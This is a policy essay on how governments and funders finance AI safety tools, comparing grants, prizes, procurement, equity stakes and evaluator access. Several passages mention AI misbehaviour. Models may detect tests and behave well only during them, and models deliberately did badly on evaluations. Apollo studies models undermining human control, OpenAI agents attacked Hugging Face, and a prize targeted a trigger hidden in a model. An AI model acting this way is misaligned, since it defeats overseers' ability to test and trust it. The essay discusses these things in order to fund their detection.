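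This suits a prize because a computer can check a mathematical proof, and several quite different methods might work. The sponsor would still have to define a medical record and set the minimum model size the method must handle and the maximum extra computing it may use. If the rules are badly written, a method that works only on tiny models could win even though it would be useless to an auditor.

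The regulatory part was a three-year timetable for mandatory standards on risk assessment, safety and security. The standards would apply only to uses with significant risks, such as critical infrastructure, and would give companies a reason to buy the tools that the grants and prizes had helped to create. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways also wanted Britain to agree common standards with the United States and the European Union, so that a startup could sell one product in all three markets.

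They admitted that startups might not win the £50 million, since pull funding goes to whoever reaches the result first. They expected startups to apply more often than large companies because most firms in the field were small. This reasoning is less convincing now that frontier developers and large security companies compete in much of this market. Excluding companies above a certain size would improve startups' chances, but the public might then miss out on the best tool.

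The British government has taken up the push funding more than the other proposals. AISI's Challenge Fund and Alignment Project together have far more than £10 million for grants, though little of it seems to have gone to startups. There is no public sign of a £50 million pull fund or the prize for privacy-preserving audits. The government's 2025 assurance roadmap began with plans for a voluntary code of ethics rather than a timetable for mandatory standards.

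In the June 2026 *UK AI Hardware Plan*, however, the government committed £150 million in advance to buying inference chips, which run trained AI models, from British companies. The newsletter tenpolicyupdates (2026), in *London Tech Week 2026*, describes this as a way to make the government an early customer for domestic startups. The chips are for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, so the government will use what it buys. A chip's speed, price and power consumption are also far easier to measure than a tool's effect on AI safety.

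The Budget plans of October 2026 reportedly include more pull funding, in the form of a £15 million AI challenge prize. Its value to toolmakers will depend on whether safety tools qualify and how much money teams get before the judging. HM Treasury also announced a £25 million cyber security "challenge fund" that month, but this may not be pull funding, because British departments also use that name for ordinary grants.

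### Proposals from 2026

Several people proposed much larger prizes for AI safety in 2026, partly because they expected founders and employees of AI companies to give away a great deal of money. The AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, argues that a prize works best when nobody can predict the winner, when judges can easily verify a solution, and when publicity would attract more people to the problem. By these standards, he thinks some fields are much more suitable than others:

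| Field | Delaney's view | Possible prize |
|---|---|---|
| Checking how companies use AI chips | Probably the best fit | A purchase commitment for devices that limit a data centre to running models, so that nobody can train new ones there |
| AI control | Fairly good | A weak model that reliably catches a stronger, deliberately harmful one within a fixed computing budget |
| Interpretability | Good for some problems | Finding a trigger that someone has hidden in a model |
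| Alignment | Hard to specify | Regular awards for the best research, or a very large prize that a panel of experts would judge |
| AI policy | Poor, because judging is too subjective | None |

The interpretability prize has a small precedent. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for working out the hidden trigger in a model that the organisers had altered. The organisers knew the answer, so entries were easy to check. But Delaney warns that interpretability changes quickly, and that a prize for a particular technique might be irrelevant within a year.

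He also argues that a donor whose investments are growing very fast can wait, pay a larger prize and still end up with more money. A reader replied that this only works if the donor expects higher returns than the competitors do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a team will value £1 million today as much as £2 million next year. The argument is weaker still for a government, which mostly borrows or taxes to pay for prizes and has no fast-growing AI shares to hold.

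Other supporters of pull funding have suggested a contest of at least $100 million with one ambitious target, top-ups to the price AI companies pay for auditing and interpretability tools, and a permanent list of rewards of $50,000 to $500,000 for smaller results. A cheaper first step would be spending a few million dollars on choosing the targets. Experts could divide imaginary money between possible results, and lawyers and economists could then work out which of those results a contract could describe.

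AI agents may have made some of these prizes unnecessary. If a problem has a reliable score, a funder can pay for agents to work on it instead, as Chen and colleagues did with their ten faults in small models. Prizes may therefore be best suited to problems that have a clear end point but no score to measure progress towards it, such as building a useful model and proving that it has a particular safety property.

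### Choosing a team or writing a test

Pull funding is most attractive if officials are bad at choosing teams in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence that this is difficult even for specialists. Experienced researchers scored proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The final test consisted of 92 pairs of proposals and used only judgements made with strong confidence. An experienced researcher would pick the preferred proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs. Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, picked it in 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

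The 77% figure measures agreement between experts. Nobody carried out the projects in the 92 pairs to see which worked better, so the experts could agree and still be wrong. Agreement would probably be lower on the closer pairs, where a funding panel spends most of its time. On the other hand, a reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and a real panel can take longer, interview the applicants and check their previous work. Even so, the officials' rankings in Howell's energy study did not predict which companies would succeed.

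A prize lets officials judge teams by what they have built rather than by their proposals. But someone has to decide what counts as success, and a mistake in the test affects every team. Delaney warns that if a large prize has badly written conditions, people will meet them without solving the problem.

An AI firewall is fairly easy to test, but a prize for one should require a test with a realistic mixture of messages and a limit on false alarms well below 5% of harmless messages. If the only condition is stopping 95% of attacks, a program that blocks every message will win. Also requiring the firewall to let through 95% of harmless messages is not enough. If a customer receives 10,000 messages a day and 100 of them are attacks, a firewall that just meets both conditions stops 95 attacks but also blocks 495 harmless messages, and the customer will probably switch it off.

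Entrants will also practise on the test if they can see it, so a winning tool may not work elsewhere. A sponsor can keep the real test secret, but it must also limit the number of attempts. If an inadequate tool has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a team that can try 20 times has a 64% chance of passing at least once. AI agents worsen this problem because a team can use them to produce many slightly different versions at almost no cost.

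Some products can behave differently during testing. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI model can do something similar without anyone intending it, since researchers have found that advanced models sometimes detect that they are being tested. A training method could then win a safety prize by teaching a model to behave well only in tests. Testing the model in situations that closely resemble ordinary use makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

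Even an honest winner may not produce anything useful. Netflix decided that the final improvement from its contest was not worth the engineering work needed to use it. A safety prize could fail in the same way if the winning tool takes a week to check each answer or needs access that no AI company would give.

A panel of judges can notice these problems, but it makes the result less predictable. Investors may be reluctant to fund a team if they don't know what the judges want, and the team may concentrate on impressing the judges. One solution is to judge the work long afterwards. A reader of *AI safety prizes* proposed spending $1 billion on 100 prizes of $10 million over 20 years. For each of ten years, ten successive juries would decide who had done most to make things go well. The juries would know much more than a panel does today, but a startup might have to wait ten years for a prize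 when it needs money now to pay salaries.

The choice between grants and prizes therefore depends on the tool. For tools for chip security, for finding planted faults and for mathematical proofs, writing a fair test is probably easier than choosing a team, which favours prizes. For a general method of aligning very capable models, nobody can yet write a test that would justify a large automatic payment, so it is probably better to choose good people and pay them in advance, even though experts often disagree about who they are.

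### Combining grants and prizes

Most teams that compete for large prizes need other funding. The software billionaire Paul Allen spent more than $20 million on the spacecraft that won the $10 million Ansari X Prize. A startup without a rich backer has to persuade investors, who will probably be less interested if its tool will have few customers after the prize. Pull funding then shares matched funding's weakness of favouring startups that can already raise money.

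A sponsor can reduce this problem by paying part of the money early, as DSIT does in the *Manchester Prize*, a planned ten-year series of awards for AI that benefits the public. In the first round, ten finalists shared £1 million to develop their ideas over eight months before competing for another £1 million, according to the UK government's *British AI pioneers share £1 million in prizes*. In the second round, up to ten finalists were each to receive £100,000 and £60,000 of free computing, for a total of up to £1.6 million of support before anyone won the £1 million prize. The first two rounds covered energy, the environment and infrastructure, but DSIT or its successor could use the same design for safety tools.

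Suppose the startup in the earlier example has costs of £1.8 million, so the £1.5 million it expects to receive is not enough. The government could raise the top-up from £40,000 to £50,000 a licence, or keep the original top-up and add an early grant of £300,000. In both cases, the startup just breaks even and the government expects to pay £1.5 million.

With the grant, the startup has to raise only £1.5 million from investors instead of £1.8 million, and the most the government can pay falls from £5 million to £4.3 million. But the government loses £300,000 if the tool fails. It also loses some of the information that a pure prize provides. A startup that privately thinks its chance of success is 10% would not spend its own money on the contest, but it might accept £300,000 and then give up. Officials would have to screen applicants for the grant or release it in small stages.

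A fund for AI safety tools could begin with ten grants of £100,000. After six months, an independent laboratory would test the prototypes on faults that the teams had not seen, and the best three would receive £300,000 each. Any tool that later passed a harder test would qualify for the top-up on its sales, even if its maker had never received a grant. The scheme would cost at most £5.9 million, excluding the tests, and £4 million of that would be reserved for tools that customers had chosen to buy.

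Early payments can also encourage teams to share what they learn. Delaney points out that a prize gives competitors a reason to hide their results, so several teams may waste money repeating the same failed experiment. He suggests smaller prizes for partial results, and even for promising failures, provided the team publishes them. Netflix similarly offered a $50,000 prize each year to the leading team, which had to describe its method publicly before collecting the money.

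## Government as customer and shareholder

A startup that wins a grant or a prize still has to find customers. A government can be the first, by paying the startup to solve one of the government's own problems. The government can also buy shares in the startup, so that taxpayers gain if the company succeeds. Britain does both through Sovereign AI, a government unit that supports British AI companies.

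### How a contract differs from a grant

A startup with a grant usually works on its own project. The British government's model *Grant Funding Agreement* (2025) has sections on eligible spending, annual reviews and monitoring, but the government may never use the tool it funds.

A research and development contract starts with a public body's problem. For example, a hospital might want to know when its AI system for reading scans has become less accurate. The hospital publishes the problem, companies propose solutions, and the hospital pays the winner to develop one. Its staff then test the tool on their own system and decide whether to buy it for regular use. The startup gets both money and a place to test its product. Some recipients of Britain's grants for online child protection tools had struggled to find such a place.

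A contract is a subsidy only if the government pays more than the tool is worth to it. Suppose a public hospital pays £2 million for a monitoring tool that will save it £1.2 million. The other £0.8 million is in effect a subsidy, which makes sense if other hospitals and their patients gain more than that. If the tool would save £3 million instead, the contract is a good purchase and involves no subsidy.

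### Britain's £180 million procurement scheme

The Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme opened in August 2026 with £100 million for startups and other small and medium-sized companies, and now has up to £180 million. Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, and most should be worth £1 million to £3 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026). Companies don't need a minimum turnover or cash reserve to apply. The scheme can also pay in advance if a company would otherwise run short of cash, which avoids the main problem with the Alignment Project's payments in arrears.

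The scheme is for technology that is past the early research stage but untested in real use. Three of its first four challenges are about using AI, one each for the health service, military systems and more efficient computing. The fourth is about the safety of AI agents, in partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre. According to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, a company could develop a method, ideally automated, for security chiefs to judge the risk of using a particular agent for a particular purpose, and could also reduce that risk through the agent's design, monitoring and controls. Four contracts of £2 million each for such tools would be worth more than the roughly £6 million that UKRI's trustworthy AI programme seems to have spent on safety tools.

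The first two contracts, in December 2026, were for other challenges. They went to Arondite, a defence technology company, and Doubleword, which makes software for running AI models (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). Arondite will receive £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces replace one AI model with another without changing the systems underneath. Doubleword will receive £2 million over 18 months to give the government access to open-weight models, which anyone can download, on computers in Britain. It aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output.

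In these two projects, the government is paying for military capability and cheaper computing. Neither is mainly a safety tool, though the ability to replace a faulty model quickly is useful. However, the two contracts use less than 3% of the budget, so they are weak evidence of how officials will spend the rest. The wording of the agent challenge may be a better guide to the government's priorities. In it, the government asks for ways to reduce risk "while supporting agentic adoption and innovation at pace". A tool that often led customers to decide against using an agent might do badly in this competition, even if its warnings were correct.

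### Contracts to test frontier models

Governments also buy tests of whether the most capable models could help someone carry out a cyber attack or make a weapon. Few companies would pay for these tests.

DSIT signed AISI's contracts on its behalf. The largest, worth £5 million, was for research and tests on models' ability to carry out cyber attacks and act on their own. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. Rethink Priorities UK, part of a non-profit research group, won the contract. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%, which should help specialists compete with cheaper general consultancies.

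In early 2024, DSIT hired Pattern Labs, an American startup, without a competition and later raised the value of its contract by half (DSIT, 2024). Capgemini, a large consultancy, won £1.875 million for just over three months' work supporting AISI's aim to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace" (DSIT, 2025). Paying a large consultancy is an indirect way to help startups. DSIT also paid a small company, Smarter Society, £2.3 million to run a fund for buying evaluations from outsiders (DSIT, 2025). This sum may include payments to the evaluators, some of which could be startups.

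In the United States, NIST ordered cyber tests from Analygence, a small business, after receiving two bids, according to the contracts database HigherGov (2025). NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) records an award to Battelle, a large non-profit research organisation. Signature Science (2025) announced a similar agreement, under which NIST can place orders worth up to $3 million but doesn't have to place any.

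The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, offered a €9.08 million tender in six parts, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The non-profit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead three years of work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and three subcontractors. If all six parts were equal, the consortium and its subcontractors would share about €500,000 a year.

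| Buyer | Supplier | Work | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, for AISI | Rethink Priorities UK | Research and tests on cyber attacks and autonomy | £5 million |
| DSIT, for AISI | Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside evaluations | £2.3 million |
| DSIT, for AISI | Capgemini | Supporting AISI's work with outside partners | £1.875 million |
| DSIT, for AISI | Rethink Priorities | Hacking exercises for AI models | £545,000 |
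| DSIT, for AISI | RAND Europe | Monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure | £348,959 |
| DSIT, for AISI | Faculty | Studying attacks on safeguards | £298,630 |
| DSIT, for AISI | Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation and advice | £293,151 |
| DSIT, for AISI | Turing Innovations | Red-teaming by human experts | £160,750 |
| NIST | Battelle | Chemical and biological tests | Up to $3 million |
| NIST | Signature Science | Chemical and biological tests | Up to $3 million |
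| NIST | Analygence | Cyber tests | Up to $2.1 million |
| EU AI Office | FAR.AI and partners | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Part of €9.08 million |

The eight British contracts are worth about £10.8 million, and Rethink Priorities won just over half of that. Pattern Labs, the clearest startup among the suppliers, won less than 3%. Most of the suppliers are non-profits, consultancies or established research organisations. They may be the right choice for one-off research, and the contracts pay for tests that investors would neglect. But the contracts have done little to help young companies build products that other customers can buy.

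### How the government invests

The Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million and normally invests £1 million to £10 million in a company. It invests alongside private investors and on market terms, according to Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026). A startup can also get up to a million AI chip-hours on public supercomputers for free, and fast visas for research staff.

Suppose the fund pays £5 million for 20% of a startup. If a larger company later buys the startup for £100 million, the fund receives £20 million, or less if the startup has issued more shares in the meantime. If the startup fails, the fund loses its £5 million. *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, an article by the law firm Travers Smith, connects this approach with the economist Mariana Mazzucato. The idea is that the government keeps its shares, and its gains on a few very successful companies cover its losses on the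 others.

This affects which toolmakers the fund can support. Suppose it makes ten of these investments, six of the startups fail, and three return only the original £5 million each. The fund then breaks even only if the last startup sells for at least £175 million. A company that makes AI firewalls could reach that price, since CrowdStrike paid $260 million for Pangea, but a company that tests biological risks for a few frontier developers probably couldn't.

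Market terms also limit how much of the investment is a subsidy. If private investors would have bought the same shares at the same price, the startup gains little from selling them to the government instead. The free computing is more clearly a subsidy.

### Has the fund backed any safety toolmakers?

Sovereign AI lists "Trust, Safety & Assurance" as one of five priority sectors. By late November 2026, it had announced investments in at least nine companies, none of which mainly makes AI safety tools.

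Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers* lists the fund's first five companies. Callosum makes software that lets different kinds of chip work together, OLIX designs AI chips, and Ineffable Intelligence is trying to build AI that can discover new knowledge. Isomorphic Labs uses AI to design drugs, and CuspAI uses it to design materials. The fund added another drug designer, Potential Sciences, in November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced an investment in Fractile, another chip designer.

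The remaining two are closer to safety work. Tech.eu's *The UK government's £500M VC fund invests in UK security startup Augur* (2026) describes Augur as a security company. Its software uses AI to detect unusual behaviour in public places and track incidents across several cameras, according to Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in security start-up Augur*, but it doesn't secure AI systems.

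Agon is building a "virtual battlefield" in which customers can train and test military AI. It could show, for example, whether a system still works as intended when an enemy disrupts its communications. That part of the product is a testing tool, but Agon also wants to help European forces outperform their adversaries. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) puts Agon's latest funding round at $70 million and names four private investment firms among the backers. Agon might therefore have raised enough without the government.

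The fund is less than a year old, and few British safety startups may have asked it for investment. It also aims to create large British companies, so it is unlikely to invest in startups whose tools have only a few customers. Its investment in Ineffable Intelligence, which is trying to make AI more capable, could even increase the need for safety tools.

### Grants for shared data and laboratories

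Sovereign AI also gives grants for what it calls "strategic assets", which so far means datasets and automated laboratories. The first round, which closed in June 2026, had £9 million for grants of at least £1 million each. Sovereign AI hopes to follow it with a programme of up to £160 million.

A company that will profit from the asset can normally get funding for up to 50% of its costs and must raise the rest privately. The limit rises to 70% if the project would not go ahead with less funding, the company asks for no more than it needs, and many others can use the result. An applicant that gives everyone open access and makes no commercial use of the asset can get 100%.

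These rules fit the argument about spillovers. Suppose a startup wants to spend £2 million on a dataset of mistakes by AI agents. If it plans to sell the data, it has to provide £1 million itself. If it makes the data freely available, the government can pay the full amount, and the startup can still sell software that uses the data, as long as the grant terms don't treat this as commercial use. The project could qualify because AI assurance is one of the programme's focus areas, but a testing tool could not because the programme doesn't yet fund software.

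### The October 2026 package

Shortly before the Budget of October 2026, HM Treasury announced more money for AI security and for British AI companies. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, gives the full total as more than £600 million. Apart from the reported £15 million challenge prize, the parts closest to AI safety tools were:

| Part of the package | Amount | Main use |
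|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A public laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, disease monitoring, and medical countermeasures |
| AISI | £120 million | Testing AI models, research and technical standards |
| Vulnerability centre | £70 million | Using AI to find security flaws in important computer systems |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber defence by AI agents, including a £25 million challenge fund for companies |
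| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | Shares in British AI companies |
| Sovereign AI procurement | £60 million | Contracts with British AI companies |

The first four items come to £415 million, but the £25 million challenge fund is the only part clearly meant for private innovators.

The figures for Sovereign AI changed slightly at the Budget. The Cabinet Office later gave Sovereign AI's increase as £140 million, not the £120 million in the table. The extra £20 million probably went to procurement, since the scheme grew by £80 million in total.

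AISI's £120 million comes on top of £240 million that the previous Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged in the 2025 spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. If AISI spent a tenth of the £120 million on outside evaluators, that £12 million would exceed the combined value of all eight British contracts in the earlier table. But AISI could also hurt some startups, because it builds its own evaluation software and gives it away.

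### Who owns the tool and who can use it

Under the Sovereign AI scheme, companies own what they develop. This is unusual in Britain. *New UK tender could show new approach to IP procurement* (Clarke-Williams, 2026) treated a similar term in a contract for AI education tools as a possible change of approach. Ownership matters to a startup because investors are unlikely to buy shares in a company that can't sell its own product.

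The government's *Intellectual Property Rights Guidance Note* (2023) reminds officials that the right to use something is often more important than owning it. A department that funds a tool should at least get a licence to use it without further payment. Otherwise it might pay for the tool's development and then have to pay again to use it.

The EU chose a stricter arrangement for its tests of frontier models. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender requires suppliers to develop evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. Secrecy stops AI developers from practising on the tests, but it also stops suppliers from selling the same test to anyone else, so they have to recover the whole cost of developing it from one customer.

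Open release is the other extreme. *Call-Off Schedule 1 (Intellectual Property Rights)* (2025), a set of standard British contract terms, allows publication under an open licence. In the agent challenge, Sovereign AI prefers tools that many organisations can adopt, "such as those built on open-source frameworks", but a company could meet this preference with a closed product built on open software. For many tools, a good compromise would be to let the startup keep its code but require it to publish how well the tool performed, including its failures. This would give other buyers some evidence of quality, which the market currently lacks.

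The contract should also cover changes to the AI system. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that British military rules require continuing assurance whenever someone modifies a model, but that these rules have not yet become concrete contract terms. If Arondite's software makes it easy to swap models, the armed forces will need new tests more often, and these tests will need funding.

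### If a larger company buys the startup

Larger companies often buy security startups, but a well-written licence protects the government's right to keep using the tool. *Schedule 6 (Intellectual Property Rights)*, a sample contract from Sell2Wales, the Welsh public procurement website, gives the buyer a free, permanent and transferable licence. A department with such a licence could keep the version it had and ask another supplier to maintain it. But it might not get updates from the new owner, and an AI firewall becomes much less useful if nobody adapts it to new attacks.

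The risk is greater when the tests are secret, because a frontier developer that bought a company testing its models for a government could gain access to the questions. Contracts for this work should therefore let the government end the agreement after a sale and require the supplier to return or delete the test material.

A government that owns shares has a financial reason to accept the highest offer, even if the sale would make the tool less independent. Suppose a frontier developer offers £100 million for a testing company and a security firm that trains no frontier models offers £80 million. With a 20% stake, the government would receive £4 million less if the company accepted the lower offer. The government probably couldn't force the other shareholders to accept the lower offer anyway. Britain's National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block some takeovers, but only on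 national security grounds, and the loss of an independent tester might not qualify.

A funder could instead require any new owner to keep selling the tool to outside customers for, say, three years, or to publish the code if it withdraws the tool. Such conditions would reduce what buyers would pay for the startup, and therefore how much early investors would risk. They make most sense when public money has paid for much of the development.

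### When the state regulates and owns

A government that owns part of an assurance company gains when new rules require companies to buy assurance, particularly if the rules suit that company's product. Owning part of an AI developer creates the opposite problem, since strict tests could reduce the value of the government's shares. If it owned part of both, the tester and the company under test would share an owner.

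Sovereign AI supports companies with money and also promises them help with procurement, independent product validation and "routes into new approaches to regulation", according to the government press release *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. The Cabinet Office now announces the fund's investments and is responsible for AISI. AISI isn't a regulator, but its test results can affect how much customers and regulators trust a model.

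Doubleword shows how the roles can overlap. In April 2026, Sovereign AI gave it free computing. In return, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *UK Launches £500M AI Fund, Backs First 7 Startups*, Doubleword gave the fund a right of first refusal, the first chance to invest in its later funding rounds. In December, Doubleword won a contract from a scheme that Sovereign AI also runs. The same unit therefore helped the company, can become its shareholder and has a reason to want it to succeed. There is no sign that anyone acted improperly, and Doubleword may well have made the best proposal.

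Outside judges reduce this problem. Independent technical experts assess applications to the procurement scheme alongside officials, according to *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The government could also publish the size of each investment. It currently treats that figure as commercially sensitive, according to DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, so outsiders can't tell how much the state stands to gain from a rule or a contract.

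For a company that sells independent tests, a government contract is usually safer than government investment. Foreign developers might hesitate to let a company partly owned by the British government test their most sensitive models. If the fund also owns shares in a developer, that developer's rivals would have another reason to distrust the testing company's results.

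## Computing power, model access and test customers

A safety startup may need things that are hard to buy even with a generous grant. A company that studies what happens inside models needs a lot of time on expensive AI chips. A company that looks for deceptive behaviour may need details of a model that its developer won't show to outsiders. A company that monitors medical AI needs a hospital willing to try its product. Governments can supply the chips and help find the hospital, but access to models depends mostly on the developers.

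### How much a tester needs to see

The UK government's 2025 assurance roadmap lists what an outside tester may need. This includes a description of what the system should and shouldn't do, its training data and answers, its algorithm and parameters, and records of how the company monitors and repairs it. Few services need all of this. The roadmap describes a range from "white box" access, which means seeing a system's inner workings, to access to documents alone. There are several useful levels in between:

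| Level of access | What the tester sees | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Policies, records and the company's own test results | Checking whether a company follows a risk-management standard |
| Ordinary use | Answers to the tester's questions | Simulated attacks on a chatbot |
| Deeper use | Unreleased versions, versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's written reasoning | Finding dangerous abilities that safeguards would hide |
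| White box | The model's parameters and internal activity | Interpretability research |
| Development | Training data, earlier versions, monitoring records and staff | Finding out when and why a fault appeared |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers got early versions of GPT-5, and that those working on cyber and biological risks could test it with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's reasoning, which helped them spot cases where it deliberately did badly on a test.

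Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that waiting to test a model until it is nearly finished is too late. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which no test of the model itself can show. Apollo's example is the attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. That attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from the argument, but its point about timing seems sound.

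### Why companies refuse

Besides worries about commercial secrets and security, the roadmap mentions companies that prioritise getting a product to market or don't realise how risky their systems are. Others have never kept good records of their systems, so they couldn't share them.

Some of these problems are fairly easy to fix. A standard list would help a hospital that doesn't know which records a tester needs. The UK government has asked a group of industry bodies to work out what each type of assurance requires. But a list won't get a frontier developer to reveal how it trains its models, because that information would be very valuable to its competitors.

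### Free public computing

The UK Sovereign AI Fund supports British AI startups from before their seed round through to later growth. It offers a startup up to a million free chip-hours, enough to run 114 chips continuously for a year. A company can get computing without selling shares, as Doubleword did.

Suppose an interpretability startup needs 64 chips for three months. That is about 140,000 chip-hours, or 14% of the maximum. If renting a chip costs £2 an hour, the free computing saves the startup £280,000, more than the largest grant from AISI's Challenge Fund. A startup that makes AI firewalls would probably need much less computing power.

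In the United States, the National AI Research Resource began offering free computing power in 2024, mainly to universities and non-profits. Small businesses could apply if they already had a federal grant, so an SBIR award might also help a startup get computing power. It is unclear whether any safety toolmaker has used the offer.

Free computing power doesn't give a startup access to closed models, because their developers don't put them on public supercomputers. The startup can develop many methods on open-weight models instead, but to test the newest closed models for hidden goals, it needs their developers' permission.

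### Testing a model without seeing it

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where software can work on data that nobody outside can read, not even the machine's owner. The hardware also produces a signed record of the software it is running, so a developer and a tester can both check that nobody has changed the software. The developer can then keep its model secret from the tester, and the tester can keep its questions secret from the developer.

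*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Each side first made a fake version of its secret material. A researcher used the fake versions to write the test code, which both organisations reviewed and approved. They then encrypted the real material and sent it to a secure enclave, which ran the test and returned the results only to the researcher who had started it.

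The "real" material in this pilot wasn't secret. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, and the transfer and computing took 71 seconds of that. The pilot therefore showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but not that it would protect valuable secrets. The researcher could still see the model's design, and testing a large model would need many connected chips, which might leak information through the timing of their messages.

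A later test involved real confidential information. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves. The testers couldn't see the model's parameters, and Google DeepMind couldn't see their questions or the model's answers.

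Enclaves could be valuable for a startup whose main product is a set of test questions, since a developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass. They are less useful for open-ended investigations, because both sides must approve the code before it runs. Enclaves also can't replace conversations with the people who trained the model.

Shared enclave software is a good candidate for public money because any toolmaker could benefit from it, but few startups could afford to develop it alone. So far, the charitable funder Coefficient Giving has paid for much of OpenMined's work, and NIST is working with OpenMined to run tests on its software. A government could also pay for a service that sets up the enclave and helps the two sides agree on a test.

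### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Startups that test everyday AI applications mainly need customers willing to give them access to those applications. In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began matching testing companies with organisations that use generative AI. IMDA hoped this would shape future standards and help the market for third-party assurance grow.

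The pilot matched 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing companies. They came from Singapore and eight other countries or territories. According to TechNode Global, the applications tested covered ten industries, including finance and health care.

Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to use at least one large language model or similar system, and had to be in use or about to go live. The tester had to be independent of the organisations that built and used the application, and had to run technical tests on the whole application instead of checking paperwork or testing only the underlying model.

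Testing the whole application matters because a model that does well in a laboratory can still fail when a company connects it to internal databases and software. The acceptable level of error also varies, since a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than a company that uses a chatbot to answer staff questions.

Singapore's economic development agency, EDB, reported that the pilot showed human experts were necessary at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Customers therefore still need startups' expertise, but a service that requires experts for every customer is much harder to expand than software.

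The AI Verify Foundation followed the pilot with a draft "Starter Kit" of voluntary guidelines on four risks: invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and attacks. It also planned to use the findings in its free testing software, which could help startups or compete with them. The matching continued from July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which was still running in 2026, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database.

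Matching gave these companies experience with real systems within a few months, which some recipients of Britain's child protection grants never got. But the number of pairs is a poor measure of market growth. A better one would be the share of the 17 organisations that later paid for more testing, compared with the share among similar organisations that didn't take part.

The UK government said in its roadmap that its £11 million assurance fund might pay for trials of new assurance tools in Britain's AI Adoption Hubs, alongside the AI systems the tools were meant to check. The fund doesn't seem to have opened to startups.

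### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Frontier developers have started making their own access arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access". Six of them have company laptops, desks and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks these redactions are justified.

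Redactions can still leave readers with little evidence for judging an assessment's conclusions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader range than the categories it had announced in October. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full version, Anthropic refused. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

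OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects many of the terms:

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, studying whether models try to undermine human control | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
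| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, with no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire | Using interpretability to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

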